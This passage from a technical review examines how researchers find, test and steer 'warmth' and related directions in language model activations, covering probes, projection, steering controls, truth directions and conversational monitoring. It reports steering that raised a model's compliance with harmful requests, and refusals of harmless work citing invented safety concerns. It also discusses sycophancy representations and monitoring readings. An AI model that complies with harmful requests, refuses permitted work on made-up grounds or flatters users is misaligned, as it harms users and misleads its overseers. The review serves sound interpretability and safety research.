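*S = [(w₊ − w₋) + (c₊ − c₋)] / 2*

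Whether the worker got the job doesn't affect either average comparison, because each side contains one sentence with each outcome. But the outcome can affect the difference between *(w₊ − w₋)* and *(c₊ − c₋)*, which measures whether sentiment changes the activations differently in warm and cold sentences.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and the averages are *w₊* = (4, 15), *w₋* = (4, 5), *c₊* = (0, 12) and *c₋* = (0, 2). Then the warmth contrast *W* is (4, 3) and the sentiment contrast *S* is (0, 10). A set with only warm positive and cold negative sentences would have a mean difference of (4, 13), which is *W + S*. This sum holds for any four averages, so the mean difference from such a set always mixes the two contrasts. Here it is mostly sentiment, because *S* is twice as long as *W*. *Contrastive Projection* recommends splitting any mixed difference into separate, named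 contrasts in this way.

After scaling each direction to length one, the average scores are:

| Sentences | Careless direction | Warmth contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, positive | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Warm, negative (kind refusal) | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Cold, positive (cheerful insult) | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Cold, negative | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The careless direction scores the cheerful insult far above the kind refusal. The warmth contrast does much better but still scores the insult higher. Crossing the sentences stops sentiment from biasing the estimate of how warmth changes the activations, but that change still overlaps with sentiment. The cosine between *W* and *S* is 0.6, so positive sentiment raises a text's score along *W*. The AUC for kind refusals against cheerful insults is therefore the most informative number to report. An AUC below 0.5 means that the score follows sentiment when warmth and sentiment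 disagree. A probe trained with logistic regression or LDA would correct much of this, because sentiment now varies within both the warm and the cold group, and these methods discount such variation.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar problem in real models. Researchers usually look for a "truth direction" by comparing correct with incorrect answers. But models tend to judge their correct answers to be correct when asked afterwards, so the direction could reflect either correctness or the model's judgement. To separate the two, Lu grouped answers by both whether they were correct and whether the model judged them correct. Lu built directions from mathematics questions and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa, in four models.

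The ordinary mean difference between correct and incorrect answers followed the model's judgement. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.87. The crossed contrast for correctness also failed to rank correct answers higher when judgement and correctness disagreed, with AUCs of only 0.17 to 0.44. The contrast for judgement predicted judgement in these cases with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.93. An overlap between the two contrasts, as in the worked example, could explain this. The model was confident in its judgement in all these cases, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise. They are still evidence that a direction can carry over to a new subject because of something other than the property it is named after.

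### Comparing directions and projecting one out

A low cosine between a warmth direction and a sentiment direction can wrongly suggest that the two have little in common. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built directions for eight emotions, including love and gratitude, in two small Qwen2.5 models. They combined these into one direction from negative to positive emotions and compared it with a sentiment direction from labelled tweets. The cosines were only 0.08 and 0.17. A single component accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text, and removing it from the emotion directions raised the cosines to 0.72 and 0.66. Even before this removal, a probe using only a tweet's scores on the eight emotions could predict its sentiment with 89 to 91% accuracy. It is therefore safer to test whether scores on the warmth direction change with a text's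 sentiment than to rely on the cosine.

Competence is a good second comparison because it is also a favourable quality. A direction for general approval would score "She solved it in an hour" above "She never solved it", although neither sentence shows whether she means well. On real messages, Deas and McKeown's warmth and competence readings were weakly negatively correlated, which is evidence that they did not both measure general approval.

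Studies disagree on how much personality directions overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agreeableness direction had a cosine of 0.33 with conscientiousness, 0.37 with openness and −0.55 with neuroticism. This pattern would be expected if the directions shared a component for how desirable a trait is. Frising and Balcells found trait directions nearly at right angles, but they used a different model and method. The warm–cold and ignorant–knowledgeable components that Geng and colleagues found can't show whether the traits overlap, because principal components are at right angles by construction.

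Agreement may not have a single direction to compare the warmth direction with. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in early layers but below 0.2 in middle layers. The direction for flattery was nearly orthogonal to both throughout. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the directions for giving in to users on facts and on opinions, and finds a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. Showing that a warmth direction doesn't track one kind of agreement in one model therefore doesn't rule out the other kinds.

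If two directions overlap, a researcher can project the competing direction out of the warmth direction, using the same formula that removes neutral components, and measure again. In the worked example, the sentiment contrast points along (0, 1). Removing it from *W* = (4, 3) leaves (4, 0). Along this new direction, both types of warm sentence score 4 and both types of cold sentence score 0, so the kind refusal scores higher than the cheerful insult.

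The projection has also removed some warmth. The gap between the average warm and cold scores was 5 and is now 4. In general, if the two directions have a cosine of *r*, the gap shrinks by a factor of

*√(1 − r²)*

If sentiment is projected out of a unit-length warmth direction, the remaining length is 0.8 when the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, and 0.44 when it is 0.9. The removed part wasn't contamination, because sentiment was balanced when *W* was calculated. The second coordinate was 3 higher, on average, in warm sentences than in cold ones with the same sentiment. Some overlap between warmth and sentiment is expected, since meaning well is a good quality. Ayesh and colleagues cite earlier psychologists who argued that valence is the largest component of warmth.

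A drop in accuracy after the projection is therefore weak evidence that the original direction tracked only sentiment. High accuracy afterwards is better evidence that it tracked something besides sentiment, provided that the projection fully removed sentiment. The study of gender in BERT showed that a new probe can sometimes recover a concept after its direction has been removed, so researchers should check by training a new sentiment probe on the cleaned activations.

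The projection does more harm if the texts used to calculate the sentiment direction also differ in warmth. Suppose the researcher calculates "sentiment" from the warm positive and cold negative sentences and removes (4, 13) from *W*. The gap falls from 5 to 2.9, and the warm positive sentences now get the same score as the cold negative ones. Texts about good and bad experiences that don't involve anyone's kindness are better for this purpose. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a suitable collection, with 56 passages for each of eight states such as relief, serenity, weariness and dread. One of the positive passages, for example, is about code that works on the first try.

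Related traits are hard to separate. When Bhandari and colleagues forced all five of their personality directions to be at right angles to each other, adding the directions to a model changed its behaviour much less. They concluded that some of the overlap between the directions was necessary, and afterwards separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

Ogasawara and colleagues found that their warmth direction overlapped with a sycophancy direction, even though their warm and cold answers agreed with the user equally. After they separated the two directions mathematically, the average activations for sycophantic answers and very cold answers were still close. They suggest that the model's representations of the two overlap in some further way. But the sycophantic and cold answers came from different datasets, so the averages also reflect other differences between the datasets. A fairer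 test would vary warmth and agreement independently within one dataset. Their own answers could supply the half that disagrees with the user, since 503 of the prompts have replies that contradict the user at all five levels of warmth.

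## Interventions: whether the model uses the direction

A warmth direction could pass every test described so far, including the one with kind refusals and cheerful insults, and still have no effect on what the model writes. Probes only read activations, so researchers test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activations along it while the model runs and checking the output.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the direction, as a hypothetical model with three coordinates illustrates. The first coordinate is 1 for warm texts and 0 for cold ones, and later layers use it to determine the model's choice of words. The second has the same values, but no later layer uses it. Probes on these two coordinates are equally accurate, but of the two, only the first affects the output when changed. The third is always 0 in ordinary text, so no probe can find it there,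 but setting it to 10 would make the output affectionate.

### Readable is not the same as stored

A probe can be accurate even when its direction is not one of the main axes along which the model arranges its texts. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A network computes many different nonlinear combinations of its input. With enough of them, some weighted sum will closely match almost any smooth property of the input, even if the network's weights are random.

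One simulation passed random pairs of numbers through 256 cosine functions with random frequencies and fed the results to a small neural network. An untrained network with about 100 units was enough for a linear probe to recover the original pairs almost perfectly.

Their remedy is to turn the regression around. An ordinary probe predicts the trait from the activation *h*. The reverse test predicts the whole activation from the trait and measures how much of the variation this prediction *ĥ* accounts for:

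*R²ᵣₑᵥ = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)*

Here *h̄* is the average activation. With 1,024 units, the untrained network scored about 0.2. A network trained to report the pair scored 0.78, or 0.99 if training also penalised large weights. The ordinary probe was perfect or nearly perfect on all three networks.

For warmth, with equal numbers of warm and cold texts, the best prediction of a text's activations is the average of its own group. If the two averages are a distance *g* apart, warmth accounts for a variance of *g²*/4. Suppose 400 coordinates vary independently within each group, each with a variance of 1, and the averages are 4 apart. The probe is 98% accurate, but warmth accounts for only 4/404, or 1%, of the variance.

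Warmth accounts for 4/404 of the variation, or about 1%, but no single direction could account for much more. The ceiling for one trait is the first principal component's share of the variation, which is 5/404 here, so warmth reaches 80% of the ceiling. If one unrelated coordinate, perhaps reflecting length, had a variance of 100 instead of 1, the probe could be just as accurate, but warmth would reach only 4% of the new ceiling. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the reverse score relative to this ceiling.

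The experiments on real networks used vision models, not language models. One model, DINOv3-B/16, processed cartoon scenes of people and animals. A linear probe recovered the figures' positions well (an *R²* of 0.88), but the positions accounted for only 18% of the variation in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, this share was 35% of the ceiling for the trained model and 5% for the untrained one. In larger models from the same family, probes recovered the positions more accurately, but the positions accounted for less of the variation. Training had therefore added structure related to the positions, but they were not the main thing the activations represented.

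A model may use a trait even if the trait's reverse score is low, since later layers can pick up a small signal as well as a large one. Testing whether it does requires an intervention. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions with low scores to work for steering in familiar settings and fail in unfamiliar ones, but they have not tested this.

### Adding a direction and removing it

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction *d* to the activations at chosen layers and tokens:

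*h′ = h + αd*

The strength *α* is hard to interpret without comparing it to the gap between the average scores of warm and cold texts. If that gap is 3, an *α* of 3 moves an average cold text to the average warm score. An *α* of 30 moves it ten times as far, well beyond the scores of ordinary text.

Removal deletes the activation's component along *d*, so that every text gets the same score:

*h′ = h − (d · h)d*

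This sets the score to zero, which isn't always neutral. In the earlier example with an arbitrary zero point, warm texts averaged −7 and cold ones −9, so "removing" warmth in this way would give every text a score well above the warm average. A safer version sets the score to the overall average *m*, which is −8 in that example:

*h′ = h − (d · h − m)d*

Steering tests whether a change along *d* can affect the output, while removal tests whether the output depends on the differences along *d* that texts normally produce.

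The researcher also has to choose where to intervene. Marks and Tegmark used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave Llama 2 13B a prompt ending in a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto. Activations in three places affected the answer: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the answer. They steered at the end of the statement, where the model might have combined the city and the country into a judgement.

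### Controls

A large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes, so the usual control is to try random directions of equal length. Galeone and colleagues did this in an experiment on output format. When they asked Google's Gemma 2 2B for data in JSON, it always wrapped the data in code-formatting marks. Adding one direction at a strength of 3.5 removed the marks from every reply, although the push was only 0.6% as long as the activations. None of 100 random directions or ten directions built from unrelated pairs of words had this effect.

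Random directions are a weak control, though. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so steering along it hardly changes sentiment, politeness or anything else a reader would notice. The control rules out the length of the steering vector as the cause of the effect, but it doesn't rule out sentiment. A researcher should therefore also steer with a sentiment vector of the same length and compare the replies.

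The second control checks whether the steered text is still coherent, since a push away from warmth could seem to work only because broken text isn't kind. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, steered Gemma 3 27B as it wrote open-ended replies and had another model judge whether the replies made sense. At most 4% were incoherent when the steering vector was up to 5% as long as a typical activation. This rose to 11% of replies when the vector was 7% as long, and to 97% when it was 10% as long.

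The third check is whether steering affects unrelated behaviour. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering often makes models substantially worse at other tasks. It recommends running short versions of standard benchmarks and measuring how well the steered model still predicts ordinary, well-written text. For warmth, one could also check whether the model still gets facts right and refuses requests it should refuse.

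The test of whether steering worked should be chosen as carefully as the texts that defined the direction. If a judge scores warmth by counting phrases like "I'm so sorry to hear that", a direction for emotional vocabulary will appear to control warmth. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that on multiple-choice tests, some models are easier to steer towards a certain answer position or token, regardless of the answer's content. The effect also varied greatly between inputs, so steering can work on average but do nothing on many prompts.

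### A probe direction that steers choices

Gilg and colleagues found a direction that both predicts and changes behaviour. They repeatedly had two models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and scored each task by how strongly each model preferred it. They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations. On tasks not used in training, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

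To steer Gemma, they added the probe's direction at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. The chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% at one end of the range of strengths to about 99% at the other. They presented every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first option can't explain the result, and random directions of equal length had no effect. (They settled on the range after seeing the results, with the help of a coherence check.)

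The same direction worked when Gemma played other characters, although the probe's training data included no character prompts. Across six personas, the average chance of choosing the task that steering favoured rose from about 5% to about 95%. One of these was an evil persona that normally preferred different tasks from the default assistant, and it chose harmless tasks when steering favoured them. If the direction simply made Gemma follow its persona prompt, steering should have pushed this persona towards harmful tasks.

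The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe was more accurate there, so better detection did not mean better steering. In Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. Several orthogonal probes could also predict preferences on familiar kinds of task, so Gilg and colleagues do not claim to have found the only preference direction.

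The direction affected open-ended conversation as well as choices between tasks. Steering Gemma in the positive direction raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65%, while steering it in the negative direction lowered its compliance with harmless requests from 100 to 70%. On some prompts Gemma refused at both extremes, citing invented safety concerns at the negative extreme and rejecting the work as beneath it at the positive extreme. Gilg and colleagues interpret the direction as a general scale of how favourably the model views a task. A warmth direction with such broad effects would be hard to distinguish from one for enthusiasm or willingness to help.

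### Truth directions and the length of the push

Marks and Tegmark compared two kinds of direction by how far each changed a model's answers. They calculated the directions from one set of statements and tested them on another, about the meanings of Spanish words. For each statement, they measured the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Call the average of this difference *P₊* for true statements, *P₋* for false ones, and *P₋′* for false ones after steering. The effect of steering is

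*(P₋′ − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)*

A value of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. For example, if *P₊* is 0.6, *P₋* is −0.4 and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.37, the effect is 0.77. A similar formula measures the opposite change. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

| Texts that defined the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
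|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus negated versions | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Which of two numbers is larger | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
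| Likely and unlikely last words | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mean-difference direction for cities was far more effective than the logistic regression direction, though both probes labelled the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap was much smaller, and the logistic regression direction was slightly better at making true statements seem false.

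Part of the gap may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it gave the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. As in the earlier LDA example, this makes the push along a trained probe's direction shorter, and it covers only part of the distance between the two averages. If the cosine between a logistic regression direction and the mean difference is 0.3, the push covers 9% of that distance. Comparing the directions at equal lengths would show how much of the advantage remains.

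The last two rows of the table use a direction derived from text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely next word or an unlikely one. This direction was a poor guide to whether statements were true in general, but in the 13B model its mean-difference version moved answers from false to true almost as well as the truth direction for cities did (0.70 against 0.77). True statements in the Spanish test set also tend to be more probable text, with a correlation of 0.95, so the model may have been responding to probability in both cases. A random-direction control would not have revealed this. A researcher who steers with a warmth direction and a sentiment direction could find a similar overlap.

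More accurate probes did not always steer the model better. Training the probes on statements about which of two numbers is smaller, as well as which is larger, made them more accurate on the Spanish statements. But in the 13B model, it reduced the mean-difference direction's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Perfect detection with the wrong effect

The June 2026 study by Galeone and colleagues is a clearer case of detection without control. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean difference between activations on questions about invented things and real ones separated the two perfectly. Pushing the activations towards "invented" made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, the opposite of what would be expected if the model used this direction to determine when to refuse.

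Galeone and colleagues built a second direction from the model's output weights. A language model has one output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and an activation that points along a token's vector makes that token more likely. They averaged the vectors for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". This direction also separated the questions almost perfectly, yet its cosine with the mean-difference direction was only 0.11. Steering with it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, without causing refusals on real questions.

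A third direction, built the same way from words such as "cannot" and "Yes", represented refusal itself. It was a weak detector, with an AUC of about 0.7, and nearly at right angles to both detection directions. Steering with the second direction turned 15 degrees toward the refusal direction raised refusals on new invented questions, compared with no steering, from 40% to 73% for obvious inventions and from 13% to 60% for subtle ones. These tests did not compare the mixture with the second direction alone. An earlier trial on 20 invented questions did, and the second direction alone produced 85% refusals and the mixture 90%. That is a difference of one answer, so there is little evidence that the turn helped.

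The removal results were similar to the steering results. When the researchers removed the component along the detection direction, the model still began its answer about the capital of Norlandia with "Nor", at almost the same probability. They measured this at the last layer, so the result shows that the component had little direct influence on the next word, but earlier layers could still have used it.

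Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about invented things, although its detection and refusal directions were also nearly at right angles. The information it used to refuse must have reached the output by some other route. In the output-format example, one direction from the output weights both detected and controlled the code marks, even though it was almost at right angles to the mean difference between activations with and without the marks. A low cosine between two directions therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is hard to steer.

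A persona can also change a probe's reading and the model's answers by separate routes. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41 to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at that time, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also gave these falsehoods higher truth scores under the persona, but the paper concludes that this shift did not cause the change in answers.

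But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by at most 13%, and in some cases not at all. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, yet accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and the results cover only linear probes. The models may have had other copies of the same information, like the gender information that survived removal in BERT. Still, these experiments suggest that a system prompt asking for kindness could raise the reading on a warmth direction and make the replies warmer without the replies depending on that direction.

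### Steering empathy and personality

Cadile also steered the three small models with their empathy directions, in three of the original five scenarios. In the scenario about coins and harassment, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the harassment but had its character keep collecting coins when steered away from empathy. When steered towards empathy, it wrote "I cannot ignore someone in distress" and had the character step in. Steering changed the character's actions as well as the tone, which is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a change in tone alone.

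Steering succeeded 65% of the time for Qwen and 62% for Phi-3, counting attempts both towards and away from empathy. Dolphin, the version of Llama without safety training, had a success rate of 94%, but this figure covers only steering towards empathy. Steering Dolphin away from empathy produced empty replies, fragments of code and "move move move move". Cadile suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering.

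The models did not receive comparable pushes, however. The strengths went up to 20 for Qwen and Phi-3 and up to 10 for Dolphin, but the empathic and non-empathic texts were much closer together in Dolphin's activations. Dividing the largest push by the gap between the groups gives a fairer comparison:

| Model and layer | Gap between groups | Largest push | Push as a multiple of the gap | Coherent replies |
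|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 20 | 16.58 | 20 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Qwen, layer 16 | 12.34 | 20 | 1.6 | 100% |
| Phi-3, layer 12 | 5.20 | 20 | 3.8 | 100% |
| Phi-3, layer 8 | 2.61 | 20 | 7.7 | 90–100% |
| Dolphin, layer 16 | 1.68 | 10 | 6.0 | 30–50% |
| Dolphin, layer 12 | 0.99 | 10 | 10.1 | 30–50% |

At both of the layers listed for Qwen, the largest push was less than twice the gap, so Qwen's coherence is weak evidence that it is robust. Push size can't fully explain when models broke down, because Phi-3 stayed mostly coherent at 7.7 times the gap, and Dolphin broke down only when pushed away from empathy. But a test of safety training would have to use pushes of the same size relative to the gap in each model.

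Cadile compared the empathy directions with random ones for detection but not for steering, so it isn't clear how often steering with a random direction would have counted as a success. This matters most for the scenario about a suicidal person, where steering succeeded exactly half the time for Qwen and Phi-3 at every layer in the published table. All three models were already fairly empathetic in that scenario without steering, which may have left less room for an increase. Coherence was also measured only roughly, by counting keywords and repetitions.

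Frising and Balcells steered personality in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts ("I make friends easily") and five typical of introverts ("I don't talk a lot"), and had it pick the five that suited it best. As they increased the strength of the extraversion direction, the model switched from introverted to extraverted statements in steps. Its replies turned into gibberish at strengths above 0.4.

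Five of the ten statements also appeared in the questionnaire that supplied the trait scores, so the test closely resembled the original material. The directions had little influence on open-ended writing, and a character description in the prompt could easily override them. A developer who wanted a warmer chatbot would face both limits, because chatbots produce open-ended text and usually have a system prompt describing how they should behave.

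Steering may change questionnaire answers more easily than behaviour because the two depend on different directions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to four models during questionnaires about risk and during tasks that involved taking risks. They built directions in nine ways, some from Big Five profiles, and found that the directions that changed the models' self-descriptions were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour. If warmth is similar, a direction could make a model agree with "I have a soft heart" without changing how it treats users.

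### One direction with four effects

A larger push along a direction does not always produce more of the same effect, and adding two directions does not always combine their effects, though people who steer models usually assume both. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) describes two experiments in ordinary language models that contradict these assumptions. In the first, a single direction steered a model towards one of four tasks, depending on the strength, without producing the other three. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

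Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector's coordinates step by step until the vector has the desired effect. Such vectors may be unnatural, because a search through thousands of dimensions can find combinations that never occur in ordinary text, like the third coordinate of the made-up model. Those combinations would reveal little about how the model represents anything. The mean difference, by contrast, comes from the model's activations on real texts.

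Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and damage the text less. In Hewitt's view, anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may really be linear in some contexts, but argues against relying on this without testing it.

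The objection is stronger when the question is what a model normally does, because the experiments don't show that a mean-difference direction for warmth would change its meaning with strength. For steering, Hewitt's reply is convincing. A push along a mean-difference direction can also produce an activation that no text would produce, and nothing guarantees that later layers will process it as a stronger version of the same trait. Gemma's refusals at both ends of the preference direction show that effects can be complicated even when nobody searched for a strange vector. A researcher should therefore report the effect at several strengths, with examples of the model's replies.

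Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Shukla used one to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, and checked whether the matching feature was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, no more than chance would predict. This doesn't prove that the vectors lack the concepts, because the autoencoder may divide concepts up differently from people, but a steering vector's name is weak evidence of what it contains.

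### Interpreting a success or a failure

Suppose that pushing a model's activations along a warmth direction makes its replies warmer, that random directions and a sentiment direction do not, and that the replies still make sense. This shows that the push, at this layer and strength, causes warmer replies. It doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when it writes warmly without being steered, because it may normally produce warmth in another way.

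Showing that a model normally uses the direction requires removing the variation along it, for example by setting every activation's score to the average. If this makes replies to a grieving user noticeably colder but doesn't affect the model's arithmetic and grammar, then those replies depended on that variation. If removal changes nothing, there are at least two possible explanations: the model doesn't use the direction, or it has another copy of the information. For example, if either of two coordinates is enough to produce a warm reply, removing only one has no effect, even though the model uses both.

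A failure to steer is even weaker evidence about whether the trait is present. The push may be at the wrong layer, as it would have been if Gilg and colleagues had steered only at the layer where their probe generalised best. It may be too weak, or so strong that it makes the text incoherent before the trait appears. A character description may override it, as in Llama 3.3 70B. The model may also represent the trait without acting on it in the situation tested, as Gemma 2 2B did with invented places. Detection scores do give some indication of how well steering will work. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering tended to work better on datasets where the two groups of activations were further apart. It also tended to work better when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. But these are tendencies across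 datasets, and the results for Gemma and Qwen are exceptions.

The outcome also has to match the kind of warmth the direction is supposed to measure. Deas and McKeown's probes measure how warm the user seems. Pushing along one of their directions might change how the model describes the user, or how much it hedges, without making its replies any friendlier. That result would count against the direction only if someone had claimed it measured the model's own warmth.

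## Readings in conversations and retrained models

Most readings so far have come from texts prepared to show a trait or its opposite. A developer monitoring a chatbot would take readings from long conversations where nobody has asked for warmth or coldness, and might keep using the same direction after retraining the model. Deas and McKeown took readings from real messages, but they used only the first message of each conversation and had no warmth labels to check the readings against.

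### Drift over ten turns

Martorell and Bianchi built directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from answers to 20 to 24 neutral questions per trait, then applied them to conversations. Eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families each had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as moving to a new city on a tight budget. Happiness is the closest of the four traits to warmth, since the prompt that defined it included a request for a warm tone.

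A direction built from single answers might stop working mid-conversation. To test this, the researchers picked 100 turns per model and added an instruction to the user's message, such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible". They deleted the instruction before taking the reading, so it could affect the reading only through the reply. The readings differed as expected for all 32 combinations of model and trait, and 31 of the differences were statistically significant. For happiness, the median gap between the happiest and saddest replies was 3.1 standard deviations of the ordinary readings.

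Without such instructions, the happiness reading fell by an average of 0.63 standard deviations between the first and tenth turns, with most of the drop between the first and second. The models may have opened cheerfully and then calmed down, or a longer conversation may shift the activations whatever the tone. The test with instructions doesn't show which explanation is right, because a shift that affects happy and sad replies equally doesn't change the gap between them. People's ratings of the replies at each turn would help.

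Either way, a fixed threshold would give misleading results. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags the lowest 1% of first replies would flag about 4% of tenth replies after readings fall by 0.63 standard deviations. In Gemma 3 4B, where they fell by 1.35 standard deviations, it would flag 16%. Comparing each reply with others from the same point in a conversation is safer.

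The position of the reading matters here too. A developer might want to take the reading at the token that opens a reply, before the model has written anything cold. For happiness, this early reading had a median correlation of 0.45 with the average over the finished reply, but for interest the correlation was negative in two of the eight models.

### How far self-ratings agreed with the readings

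At every turn, Martorell and Bianchi also asked each model to rate its own state from 0 to 9. They asked in a copy of the conversation, so the questions couldn't affect later turns. The most likely digit hardly varied, so they averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

Over the ten turns, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points while the happiness reading fell. The researchers then removed these trends and estimated how much the rating changed, in standard deviations, when the reading was one standard deviation higher:

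| Trait | Reading during the reply before the question | Reading after the question, just before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Readings taken before the question explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings, and those taken after it explained 8.4%. Asking how the model had felt "while writing your last response" made little difference. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering only the conversation before the question barely changed the ratings for three of the four traits, although it moved the readings of the last reply by at least nine standard deviations. Steering from the question onwards had most of the effect of steering throughout.

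Poor agreement could come from problems with the readings or the ratings. The ratings look like the weaker measure, because each trait's rating was related as much to the readings for other traits as to the reading for that trait, and the ratings changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's. A low self-rating for warmth would therefore be poor evidence against a high reading. Agreement also depends on the analysis. An earlier version of the study reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between ratings and readings taken before the question in Llama 3.2 3B. That version used fewer conversations and a plain mean difference, among other changes, so it isn't clear why the result was so different.

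### Readings from graded system prompts

*Neural Transparency* describes an interface for people who design their own chatbots. The interface takes its readings at the last token of the system prompt, before any conversation, and shows them in a chart of the chatbot's expected traits. *Neural Transparency* checks the readings with 25 system prompts per trait, which the language model Claude Haiku wrote to express the trait at five levels. The level accounted for 73 to 90% of the variation in the readings for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, just over half for sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination.

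An empathy reading can therefore reflect intermediate levels as well as extremes. The percentages are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best average fit on these same prompts. They also found that shorter prompts gave more extreme readings than longer ones with the same meaning, so a one-line prompt could get a higher empathy reading than an equivalent page of instructions.

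Researchers asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits, then treated the readings as the correct answers. The predictions differed significantly from the readings for 11 of 15 traits, and people expected more empathy and honesty than the readings indicated. The test doesn't show how the chatbots behaved, since a model can ignore its prompt. Without independent ratings of the chatbots' replies, it is hard to say whether the people or the readings were wrong.

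The people who saw the chart trusted their chatbots more than those who didn't (5.6 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale). They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar trait readings. A company that shows users a "warmth score" could likewise gain their trust without having tested whether the score predicts anything.

### Warmth as a default

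Many chatbots are warm without being told to be. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored replies for each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering along the trait's mean-difference direction. The researchers called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was *steerable* if it scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10 points. It was *intractable* if it started below 70 and its score hardly changed with steering, or if the model would not produce examples of it.

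Empathy, gentleness and patience were natural in both models. The traits that steering changed most included exaggerated forms of warmth: enmeshment (an overly close bond with a patient) in Qwen, and excessive validation and sycophancy in gpt-oss. A developer who wants to make an already empathetic model warmer should check that it isn't becoming more flattering instead.

A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it will count as "natural" even if the direction strongly affects the model, and the label doesn't mean that the trait is hard to change. Steering away from empathy would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the negative direction. They also had no random directions for comparison, and gpt-oss judged its own replies. Moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model, so the categories are rough.

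### Five models trained to be warmer

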